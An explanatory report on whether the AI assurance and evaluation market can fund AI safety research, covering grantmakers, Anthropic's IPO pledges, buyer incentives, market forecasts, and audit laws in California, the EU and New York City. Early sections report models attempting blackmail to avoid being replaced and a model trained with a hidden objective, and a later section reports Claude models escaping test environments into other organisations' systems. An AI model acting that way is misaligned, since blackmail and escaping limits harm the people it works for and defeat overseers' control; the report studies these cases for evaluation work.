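# AI assurance and cognitive measurement markets as a source of funding for safety research

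## What is being sold, and how is safety research paid for now?

AI assurance services give outsiders evidence about whether an AI system, or the company that built it, meets stated claims or standards. AI developers, insurers, governments and businesses that use AI models buy these services from nonprofits, start-ups and established testing firms. Some people in AI safety, the field that works on keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, hope that income from these services can support research that has relied mostly on donations. Whether it can depends partly on what the services consist of, how much money the research already gets, and who provides that money.

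### The services

An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Cybench tests capability through a set of cybersecurity exercises in which a model must break into practice systems. The hardest exercises take people days. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, noted in a call for proposals that British and American government institutes had used Cybench to examine Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

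Tests of behavioural tendencies measure what a model does when nobody has told it to misbehave. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. The researchers counted how often each model tried blackmail, and several tried it in most runs.

Interpretability methods examine a model's internal workings to explain or predict its behaviour. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams that knew nothing about the training to find it. Three succeeded, using tools that included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can label.

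"Cognitive measurement" is a convenient term for measuring a model's abilities, tendencies and internal processes. It is not an established market category, and a buyer today would order an evaluation or an audit.

An audit checks an organisation's claims and practices against a standard, usually with access to non-public information. In January 2025 the certification firm Schellman certified Anthropic's internal system for managing AI against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard. This kind of certification establishes that a company has certain procedures and follows them, but does not establish that its models are safe.

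*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much more extensive audits. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims using evidence such as model internals, governance records and staff interviews. They would examine the whole company, because a model that does well on every test can still be stolen, or cause harm inside the company before release. The paper sets out four levels of assurance, from the best of current practice to a level at which auditors could rule out material deception by the company. It acknowledges that the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of its many co-authors work for organisations that carry out assessments or insure AI risks, so its case for more auditing comes partly from prospective suppliers.

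Public scorecards resemble audits but are different. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies, and it placed OpenAI first for risk assessment and the French developer Mistral last overall. Earlier editions relied on public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies, whereas an auditor would ask to see the companies' files.

### Who pays for the research

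Philanthropy is the best documented source of funding for safety research. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, last updated on 1 November) from Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists thirteen grantmakers with their giving in 2025 and expected giving in 2026, though the totals do not all cover the same things.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
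| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | For 2025, the public grants of two funds, one of them for catastrophic risks in general |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | An estimate for a programme that also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Money it directs for donors; the 2026 figure was a target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | For 2026, an upper limit across all its focus areas |
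| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | A plan in an August job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | For 2026, its main grant round only |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m | A mix of published totals and estimates |

The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both sums are rough, because some money appears twice when one funder on the list gives to another, and some goes to other causes. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, also shows growth in a narrower count of commitments to technical safety work, security and building up the field: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and over $1 billion on course for 2026. August 2026 alone brought $352 million, slightly more than all of 2025. Some of these commitments cover several years, so researchers' spending will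 probably rise more slowly.

AI companies' own safety budgets may be as large, though outsiders can see very little of them. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the company's spending on compute for training, research and internal use at $5.9 billion or more in the first half of 2026. Six per cent of that is about $350 million, excluding salaries. This calculation applies one week's share to half a year and assumes that both sources define "research" the same way, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

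Safety headcounts are less flattering. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Companies also spend safety money on things other than research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that the new safety monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 added about 20% to compute use. This is a running cost that doesn't necessarily produce new knowledge.

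Government funding is smaller where figures exist. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million. The fund also draws on charities and on companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and nobody has published how much each contributed, so the government's share is unknown. In the United States, Manifund lists AI Forge, a programme of two federal research agencies that offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for one year's work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. These sums exclude what the government institutes spend on their own staff and testing.

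The remaining source, commercial income, is small. No tally like Manifund's covers it, and the best evidence is the accounts of individual evaluators, discussed later. The typical case is still a research nonprofit such as FAR.AI, which secured more than $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

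### Why people worry about grants

Funding tripled in a year, and complaints about it are mostly about where the money comes from. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 column above and 54% of the 2026 one. Its main funders are one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who give through their foundation Good Ventures. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all causes, of which just over $200 million came from other donors. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, so a grantee funded by both organizations may in effect depend on one donor. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* found that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

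Grants are short compared with the time it takes to build a research group. Open Philanthropy's call for evaluation work offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million, lasting six months to two years. Even the very large recent grants last only two or three years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy models, was awarded more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, was awarded $68 million over three.

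Priorities also change, sometimes abruptly. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025, then closed in August 2026. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund's compilers think the money never materialised. The Future of Life Institute has paused its PhD fellowship, and an industry-backed fund of about $10 million appears to be winding down. Funding can also exceed expectations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round after forecasting $14–28 million, but organisations can't hire permanent staff on the chance of such an increase.

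Sam Bankman-Fried promised his cryptocurrency fortune to AI safety and other causes favoured by the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. The money vanished when his exchange FTX collapsed. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* mentions that loss in describing the next expected fortune, which comes from AI companies.

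### The Anthropic money

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. Three pools of charitable money depend on those shares, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out the terms of each.

The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged stock worth an estimated $23 billion, which the company would match with about $53 billion more. The news site TechCrunch valued the fund and the matched employee pledges together at about $156 billion, at $95 a share. The seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, some $112 billion at the offer price. The company's filing describes those pledges as voluntary and revocable.

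Little of this is available yet, because most holders face a lockup of up to 180 days and the founders face one of up to a year. Employees may also put their shares in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for paying out.

It is also unclear how much will go to safety research. The Public Benefit Fund has given AI's effect on jobs as an example of its focus, and Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported that the fund's recipients and governance were still undecided. Employees' gifts look more promising, because interviews summarised in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* suggest that much of that money will go to effective-altruist groups and AI safety research. If 1% of the employees' pledges and the company's match went to safety research, the field would receive about $760 million,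 more than every grantmaker in Manifund's table gave in 2025.

A windfall on that scale would undercut the simplest argument for commercial income, which is that safety research is short of money. Even now, that may not be true. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time, and it recently approved a $10 million grant twelve days after the first conversation.

The windfall would also create a conflict of interest. If an evaluator that depends on gifts from Anthropic shareholders found something alarming in an Anthropic model, publishing the finding could lower the share price and reduce the donors' capacity to give. A fall from about $95 to $87.64 in the first days of trading cut the $156 billion estimate by $12 billion, which is roughly twenty times the 2025 total in the table. At the offer price of $83, the estimate would be roughly $136 billion by Canelakes' arithmetic. The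 conflict would weaken once donors sold their shares and held cash or other investments, though they may stay loyal to their former employer after selling.

Some funders already treat this as a conflict of interest. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Tuna and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic and moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The better argument for commercial income is therefore that it diversifies funding, since a bank or hospital that pays for an evaluation does not lose money when the result embarrasses the developer.

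### From a market to research

The assurance market can fund research in three ways. A firm can spend the surplus from routine assurance work on research. A client can pay for work that itself produces research, such as a test for a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure, provided that the contract lets the evaluator publish the method. Or investors can back a firm because they expect a market later, and the firm can spend some of their money on research in the meantime. Halcyon Futures, which starts and funds new safety organisations, makes such investments of up to $5 million and sometimes much more. Two ideas from economics explain why none of these ways is certain to fund research.

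A public good is something people can use without paying for it, and published research is the standard example. Suppose a reliable test for deception in AI models would cost $5 million to develop and would be worth $1 million to each of twenty companies. The test is worth $20 million in total, four times its cost, but no single company will pay for it, and each does best if another pays and publishes. Cybench had this problem, and a philanthropist paid for it. A confidential report on one company's model doesn't have this problem, because the seller can withhold it from anyone who hasn't paid. Markets will therefore supply reports more readily than the methods behind them.

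An external cost is a harm that falls on people outside a transaction. Suppose a $3 million investigation would prevent $10 million of expected damage from a model, but only $1 million of that damage would fall on the developer. The developer then has no financial reason to commission the investigation. The other $9 million would fall on outsiders, who may be nearly everyone in the case of the gravest risks. Law and insurance can make the developer bear part of that cost, which gives it more reason to pay for the investigation.

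## Who buys AI assurance, and what makes them buy it?

Evidence is worth paying for when it might change a decision. Suppose a company can earn $2 million by launching an AI product, but there is a 10% chance that the product has a fault that would cost the company $30 million. Without a test, launching loses $1 million on average, so the company doesn't launch. A perfect test would let it launch in the 90% of cases where there is no fault, for an average gain of $1.8 million, so the test is worth up to $1.8 million to the company. Now suppose the fault does the same $30 million of damage, but only $5 million of it falls on the company. Launching without the test earns $1.5 million on average, and the test adds only $300,000. The test is worth five-sixths less to the company, even though the product is just as dangerous.

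The other $25 million is an external cost. Every buyer of AI assurance ignores some external costs, but which ones they ignore varies, so the mix of buyers affects which dangers the market funds research on.

### The buyers

AI developers use evaluations to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to give it. They also use them to persuade customers and officials that the decision was sound, and outside evaluations are more persuasive for this than the developer's own. Any developer also has a commercial reason to pay to find faults early, because some faults hurt it directly. In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'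 Safety Accord*.

A developer has much less reason to measure harms that nobody could trace back to it, such as a little help with a weapons project. The same goes for harms large enough to bankrupt it, because a bankrupt company loses no more if the damage is a trillion dollars than if it is a hundred billion. Delay also discourages outside evaluation, since a developer that waits a month for an evaluator may lose customers to rivals that don't.

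A law requiring every developer to wait for testing would remove the competitive disadvantage of waiting, and some developers now want one. In 2024 Anthropic argued that industry, government and academia should work out third-party testing by trial and error. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal requirement that models above a threshold of computing power undergo outside testing. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators, describes both positions. A testing requirement would probably burden small developers more than large ones, so a large developer could support it out of self-interest.

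Businesses that use AI, usually called deployers, want to know whether a product works for their own task and how closely their staff must watch it. A hospital, for example, needs to know whether a diagnostic tool misses tumours in patients like its own. Few deployers hire independent assessors, even though they far outnumber developers and so ought to be the market's main customers. Partnership on AI's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust* attributes this partly to unclear regulatory expectations and limited awareness. The organisation, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, also reports that clients request monitoring after deployment less than any other service, even though AI agents now act for long stretches without supervision.

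Tests for deception look easier to sell than tests for dangerous biological knowledge, even if the biological danger is greater. A company that uses a model to process invoices might well pay to find out whether it would deceive the company's own staff, but has almost no reason to find out whether it could help somebody else build a pathogen.

An investor in an AI company wants to know whether a safety failure could wipe out the investment. Limited liability caps the loss, so someone with a $100 million stake can lose no more than that, even if the model does $100 billion of damage. A pension fund with investments across the whole economy has a broader interest, because an AI disaster would hurt its other holdings too. Such funds probably have the strongest financial reason of any investor to pay for work on extreme risks, but there is little sign that they do. The British market study discussed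 below mentions venture capital as a source of funding for assurance firms, but does not mention investors as customers.

An insurer uses evaluations to decide whether to cover a client, at what premium and with what exclusions. It also has more reason than a single deployer to examine the underlying model, because if it covers 500 businesses that use the same model, one fault could produce 500 claims. But policies limit what the insurer pays, so under a $50 million limit, a $5 billion accident costs it no more than a $50 million one.

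Insurers also have little reason to measure harms for which no court would award damages. In its summary of *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, Partnership on AI says that insurance will mainly cover risks of legal liability. It also warns against treating insurance as a ready-made way to create demand, because insurance needs many of the same foundations that assurance still lacks. Insurance and assurance could eventually reinforce each other, as better assessments make cover easier to price and insurers send clients to assessors. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, favors speeding this up by making liability insurance compulsory for developers.

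Governments buy evidence about AI systems when they procure them, write rules for them or consider restricting a dangerous model. They have the best reason of any buyer to measure harm to bystanders, because bystanders can vote. This incentive is weaker for harm to people abroad, who can't vote in their elections, and that may be one reason for international efforts. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

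Politics also affects whom governments will hire. Officials in the Trump administration distrusted evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. David Sacks, formerly the administration's chief AI adviser, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Some evaluation firms have since met with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But if the distrust persists, public contracts may go to accounting and testing companies that do no safety research.

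### How big is the market?

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), provides the most detailed count. It estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employed 12,572 people and contributed £1.01 billion in gross value added. Gross value added is roughly the value of what firms produce minus what they buy from other firms, so their revenue would be higher.

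Only 84 of the 524 were specialists in AI assurance. Another 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms, and 33 were what DSIT called in-house adopters. The specialists contributed £360 million, or about £4.3 million each, and most of them were small. The total therefore covers much more than independent assessors selling to outside clients, and it probably includes companies that check their own systems. It omits nonprofits, universities and research institutes, on the grounds that they don't provide commercial services. Those organisations produce much of the published research on testing advanced models.

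Probably only a small part of the £1.01 billion concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, though the study gives no figure. The specialists' main customers were in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. They bought advice, training and help with procedures, or technical tools for assessing particular systems. The total includes, for example, what a bank pays a consultant to write its AI policy, which does not support research on whether a model would hide its intentions.

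DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders supports this. Of those surveyed, 98% were familiar with risk assessments and 94% with performance testing, but only 35% had heard of red teaming, a large part of frontier safety work in which testers attack a system or try to make it misbehave. Most buyers wanted to protect their reputations. Only 44% of respondents felt comfortable showing that their AI systems complied with existing British regulations, so assurance providers had plenty of ordinary compliance work to sell before turning to more unusual dangers.

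Another reason developers dominate the supply of assurance is that an assessor needs access to a model and information about how it was built, and developers already have both. This makes them the best placed to do the work, but DSIT found that members of the public did not trust assurance that came only from a profit-motivated developer.

DSIT's headline forecast was that the British market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035. Frontier Economics, the consultancy that did the economic analysis for DSIT, explains in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* that it assumed growth would continue at about the rate of the previous five years. Starting from £1.01 billion in 2024, the forecast requires growth of roughly 18% a year for eleven years. Extending a trend this far is a weak basis for a forecast, especially in an industry where most firms were new. The number of specialist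 firms had risen from 17 in a 2023 study to 84.

The study also estimated the gap between what firms were selling and what customers might be willing to spend at £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion. Frontier Economics named several reasons for the gap, including that buyers can't judge what they are buying and that benefits go to people who don't pay. The second reason is the public-good problem again, this time in an ordinary commercial market.

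Other forecasts from 2024 were much higher. Juniper Ventures, which invests in companies of this kind, predicted that the world market for "AI assurance technology" would grow from about $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. It counted almost any product that reduces risks from AI. For the forecast to hold, the market would have to more than double every year and reach about $15 billion in 2026.

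No later count using the same definition seems to exist, but people in the business don't talk as if this has happened. In *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, Wahl (2026) judged in May 2026 that demand was still well below where it needed to be. Wahl wrote this for Armilla, which sells AI assurance and insurance and so has an incentive to report strong demand.

The British government has not relied on the trend either. In September 2025 it published a plan for third-party assurance, which it had promised by the end of 2024, and attached an £11 million innovation fund. It also said in 2024 that it intended to bind the developers of the most powerful models by law, but there is still no such law. The 2024 forecasts are best read as estimates of what the market might become if something made people buy assurance.

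### Paying because the law says so

Organisations buy independent assurance because of regulation, liability and market expectations, according to Partnership on AI's summary. There is some evidence that regulation has this effect. British buyers were looking to the EU's AI Act and New York's bias-audit law when they sought assurance, according to research that DSIT cites. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, concluded in July 2025 that regulation had encouraged assurance to some extent.

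The most influential recent proposals would have governments license private inspectors rather than employ their own. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, calls this arrangement "regulatory markets". The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk, and licenses private regulators, which develop their own methods of checking for that outcome. AI companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of their choice. The government checks the regulators' results and withdraws the licence of any that allow too much risk.

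This design gives private regulators a reason to do research. A regulator that found a cheaper or more accurate way to measure a danger could win clients from its competitors. But it would also have a reason to keep the method secret, so the research might not spread. A regulator could also win clients by being lenient, which is the main objection to letting developers choose and pay their own regulators.

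Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser, has proposed a voluntary version called "private governance". Companies that met a private body's standards would get protection from some lawsuits over harm their models cause. Unlike Hadfield's proposal, which creates demand through an obligation, Ball's relies on this reward, which works only if companies are afraid of being sued.

Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for the idea, turned Ball's version into model legislation, according to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI. Fathom calls the private body an independent verification organisation, or IVO. In a July 2026 statement, Fathom (2026) described a market in which licensed verifiers compete, are free to improve their methods, and answer to a single public standard. The government would revoke the licence of any verifier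 whose work failed in practice. Fathom argues that any particular test would be out of date soon after a legislature wrote it into law, which seems right given how quickly models have overtaken benchmarks.

### California's two laws

California has also written IVOs into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney that Fathom sponsored, on 9 September 2026, and it became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, as the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows. LawAI's essay wrongly reports that the bill failed.

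The essay's description fits an earlier version of the bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the legislature's digests of successive drafts, shows that the bill once offered certified developers a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care. In an injury lawsuit, the court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. In that version, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and decertify those that fell short. A later draft would have set up a state commission on AI standards. The enacted law contains none of this, so the liability shield did fail. The shield was the part of the bill that would have given developers the strongest reason to buy assurance.

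The enacted SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write, by the start of 2028, criteria for designating IVOs. An IVO must have the expertise to assess AI risks and must be free of the assessed company's control. The company may pay it reasonable market rates, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. The IVO must also send the agency and the legislature an annual report summarizing its methods, but it may omit trade secrets from the summary. These reports could make some useful knowledge public, though an IVO will presumably withhold a valuable new technique as a trade secret.

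The companion law, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 (Chapter 178), covers people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law. The agency must open a public registry of these auditors by January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell such an audit without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors may not seek a job with a client during the audit or take on a client if another interest would compromise their judgement. They must give their report to the client, but the legislature's digest mentions no duty to publish it.

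Neither law requires anyone to hire an auditor. SB 813 says so expressly, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. The remaining reward for an audit is modest. In a lawsuit over harm, a court may consider that the audit met a recognised standard, but this does not settle the case. California has therefore regulated the sellers of audits while leaving demand roughly unchanged.

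OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would add a California standard while national and international ones were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

California may later require AI developers to buy assurance. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued nine days after signing the bills, moved the deadline for the IVO criteria forward to May 2027 and the registry work to December 2027. It also asked for advice on requiring large developers to have IVOs on site. The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November with Hadfield among the expert advisers, call for mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework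 is getting even stronger* (2026). Most of them would need new legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign it.

### Washington, Connecticut and Brussels

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create a national market for AI assurance by requiring the largest frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs. The IVOs would audit how the developers handle risk and report to federal overseers. Requirements would vary with developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with others on 23 July 2026.

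The bill is far from law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan's office said the bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones. Congress could therefore replace California's rules after an IVO has built its business around them.

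Even if the bill passes, it will create few customers, because it targets only a handful of companies. If, for illustration, ten developers each spent $20 million a year on compulsory audits, the total would be $200 million, about a third of the 2025 grants in Manifund's table. Most of that audit money would have to pay for the audits themselves.

A Connecticut law passed in spring 2026 lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs in a pilot lasting several years. According to LawAI's essay, certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it from liability. The pilot is therefore the closest thing to a test of Ball's idea that companies will pay for verification if it lowers their legal risk, but it is too new to have produced results. Virginia has only told a state commission to study the IVO model.

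The White House has tried to persuade AI companies to have their internal controls audited. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies that train frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor that assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

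Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to using independent evaluators, so the accord probably adds little to their demand. It may add more at companies that hadn't. A company could also satisfy the wording by hiring an ordinary auditor to confirm that its procedures exist, without anyone testing a model. The most promising line may be that the signatories accepted it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, as reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

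The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as doing their own tests, so outside evaluators get only part of the work.

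A company can skip the outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it shows that its model is as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when it looks for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and finds none. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it means that their scarcity also reduces demand for them.

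Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to meet the Act's requirements, but it can do so another way. Providers can carry out the required assessment themselves for most of the uses that the Act calls high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. The Act therefore creates a lot of compliance work, but not as much demand for independent assessors.

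### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best available test of whether a mandate produces real audits. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions have had to get an independent bias audit every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use such a tool.

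The auditor mainly calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides each group's rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

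For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5% of the sample, and notices to applicants from 13. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool counts as one that substantially assists a decision, so a missing report might mean that the employer uses no such tool, has decided the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell which.

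Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer with an embarrassing result could also have stopped using the tool, or decided that the law had never covered it, and published nothing.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on the city's enforcement. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received two in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know when an automated tool has rejected them. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about these tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

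Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, another 2024 study, and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. Auditors struggled to get data, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Industry lobbying had also helped narrow the definition of the tools the law covers. Fines start at no more than $500, so an employer could reasonably conclude that an audit would cost more than being caught without one.

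Not all of this would carry over to frontier AI. New York has a huge number of employers and no easy way to see which ones use a screening tool, whereas regulators know who the leading AI developers are. A threshold based on computing power also gives a company less room to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

Buyers will probably be just as tempted to choose the cheapest audit that satisfies the rule. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement. Bauer-Kahan argued that strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show. New York's experience supports O'Shaughnessy's view more, though its requirements are hardly strong enough to test Bauer-Kahan's.

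Even perfect compliance in New York would have funded many audits but little research, because an auditor can calculate an impact ratio with a spreadsheet. A mandate funds research when it requires a result that nobody yet knows how to deliver cheaply. The FRONTIER Act comes closer because it would hold companies and verifiers to the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk" and leave the verifiers to work out how to measure it. That approach works only if the government can tell when a verifier's measurements are wrong.

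## Can buyers tell a rigorous evaluation from a weak one?

Private customers may find it as hard as governments do to spot a wrong measurement. A company usually buys an evaluation because it can't do the testing itself, so it is badly placed to judge how well someone else did it. An evaluator that funds research into better methods recovers the cost only if customers notice the improvement and pay more for it.

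### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) analyses this problem using second-hand cars. Sellers know whether their car is a "lemon" (a bad car), but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they don't sell. The share of lemons on sale then rises, and buyers offer even less.

The same thing could happen to AI evaluations. Suppose a rigorous evaluation costs $1 million to carry out and is worth $1.5 million to the buyer, while a weak one costs $100,000 and is worth $100,000. If half of evaluations are rigorous and buyers can't tell which, an evaluation is worth $800,000 on average, and buyers will pay no more than that. Rigorous suppliers would lose at least $200,000 on every sale, so they would leave the market. Only weak evaluations would remain, at $100,000 each, even though buyers would pay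 over $1 million for a rigorous one if they could recognise it.

Rigorous suppliers could survive if they made up at least 64% of the market, because the average evaluation would then be worth $1 million. But at that price a weak supplier makes $900,000 on each sale. That profit would attract more weak suppliers and reduce the rigorous suppliers' share again.

Trade can stop altogether when there are many grades of quality. In Akerlof's example, with the figures scaled up to dollars, owners value their cars at between $0 and $2,000, spread evenly, and buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their car at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $1,000. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though each is worth more to a buyer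 than to its owner.

Research makes a rigorous supplier worse off when buyers can't see the improvement. Suppose a new method adds $200,000 to the cost of an evaluation and $400,000 to its value. The buyer and supplier together would gain $200,000, but a buyer who can't see the difference pays the same price as before, so the supplier bears the entire added cost.

The buyer of an evaluation may never find out whether it was rigorous, whereas a car buyer finds out about a bad car within a few months. A careful evaluator that finds nothing and a careless one that misses everything both deliver a clean report. Suppose 5% of models have a serious hidden fault, and a weak evaluator catches only a tenth of those faults. If a customer buys ten weak evaluations, there is a 63% chance that none of them missed a serious fault. Economists call such a service a credence good, because the buyer has to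 take its quality on trust even after using it.

Expert buyers, such as leading AI developers, can probably tell a good evaluator from a bad one. But developers often buy evaluations to convince insurers, customers or officials, and if those audiences can't tell the difference, developers gain little by paying for a better evaluation.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested experimentally how people cope in a market for AI systems with hidden defects. Over ten rounds, participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could hand each decision to an AI system they chose from a pool of ten. Participants who knew nothing about the systems' quality used AI too little when few systems were bad and too much when many were, and they learned little from round to round. Others saw each system's accuracy score but not a second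 score for its data quality. They avoided bad systems at high rates, and the improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though it was smaller when most of the pool was bad.

An incomplete signal can therefore be very useful if it is accurate. Participants in the experiment could rely on the scores because the researchers had set them, but buyers of AI evaluations have no comparable signal.

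### Why quality is hard to see

Evaluators themselves doubt how far their results carry over to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). The 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than a hundred experts, explains that current techniques often fail to predict real-world performance, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

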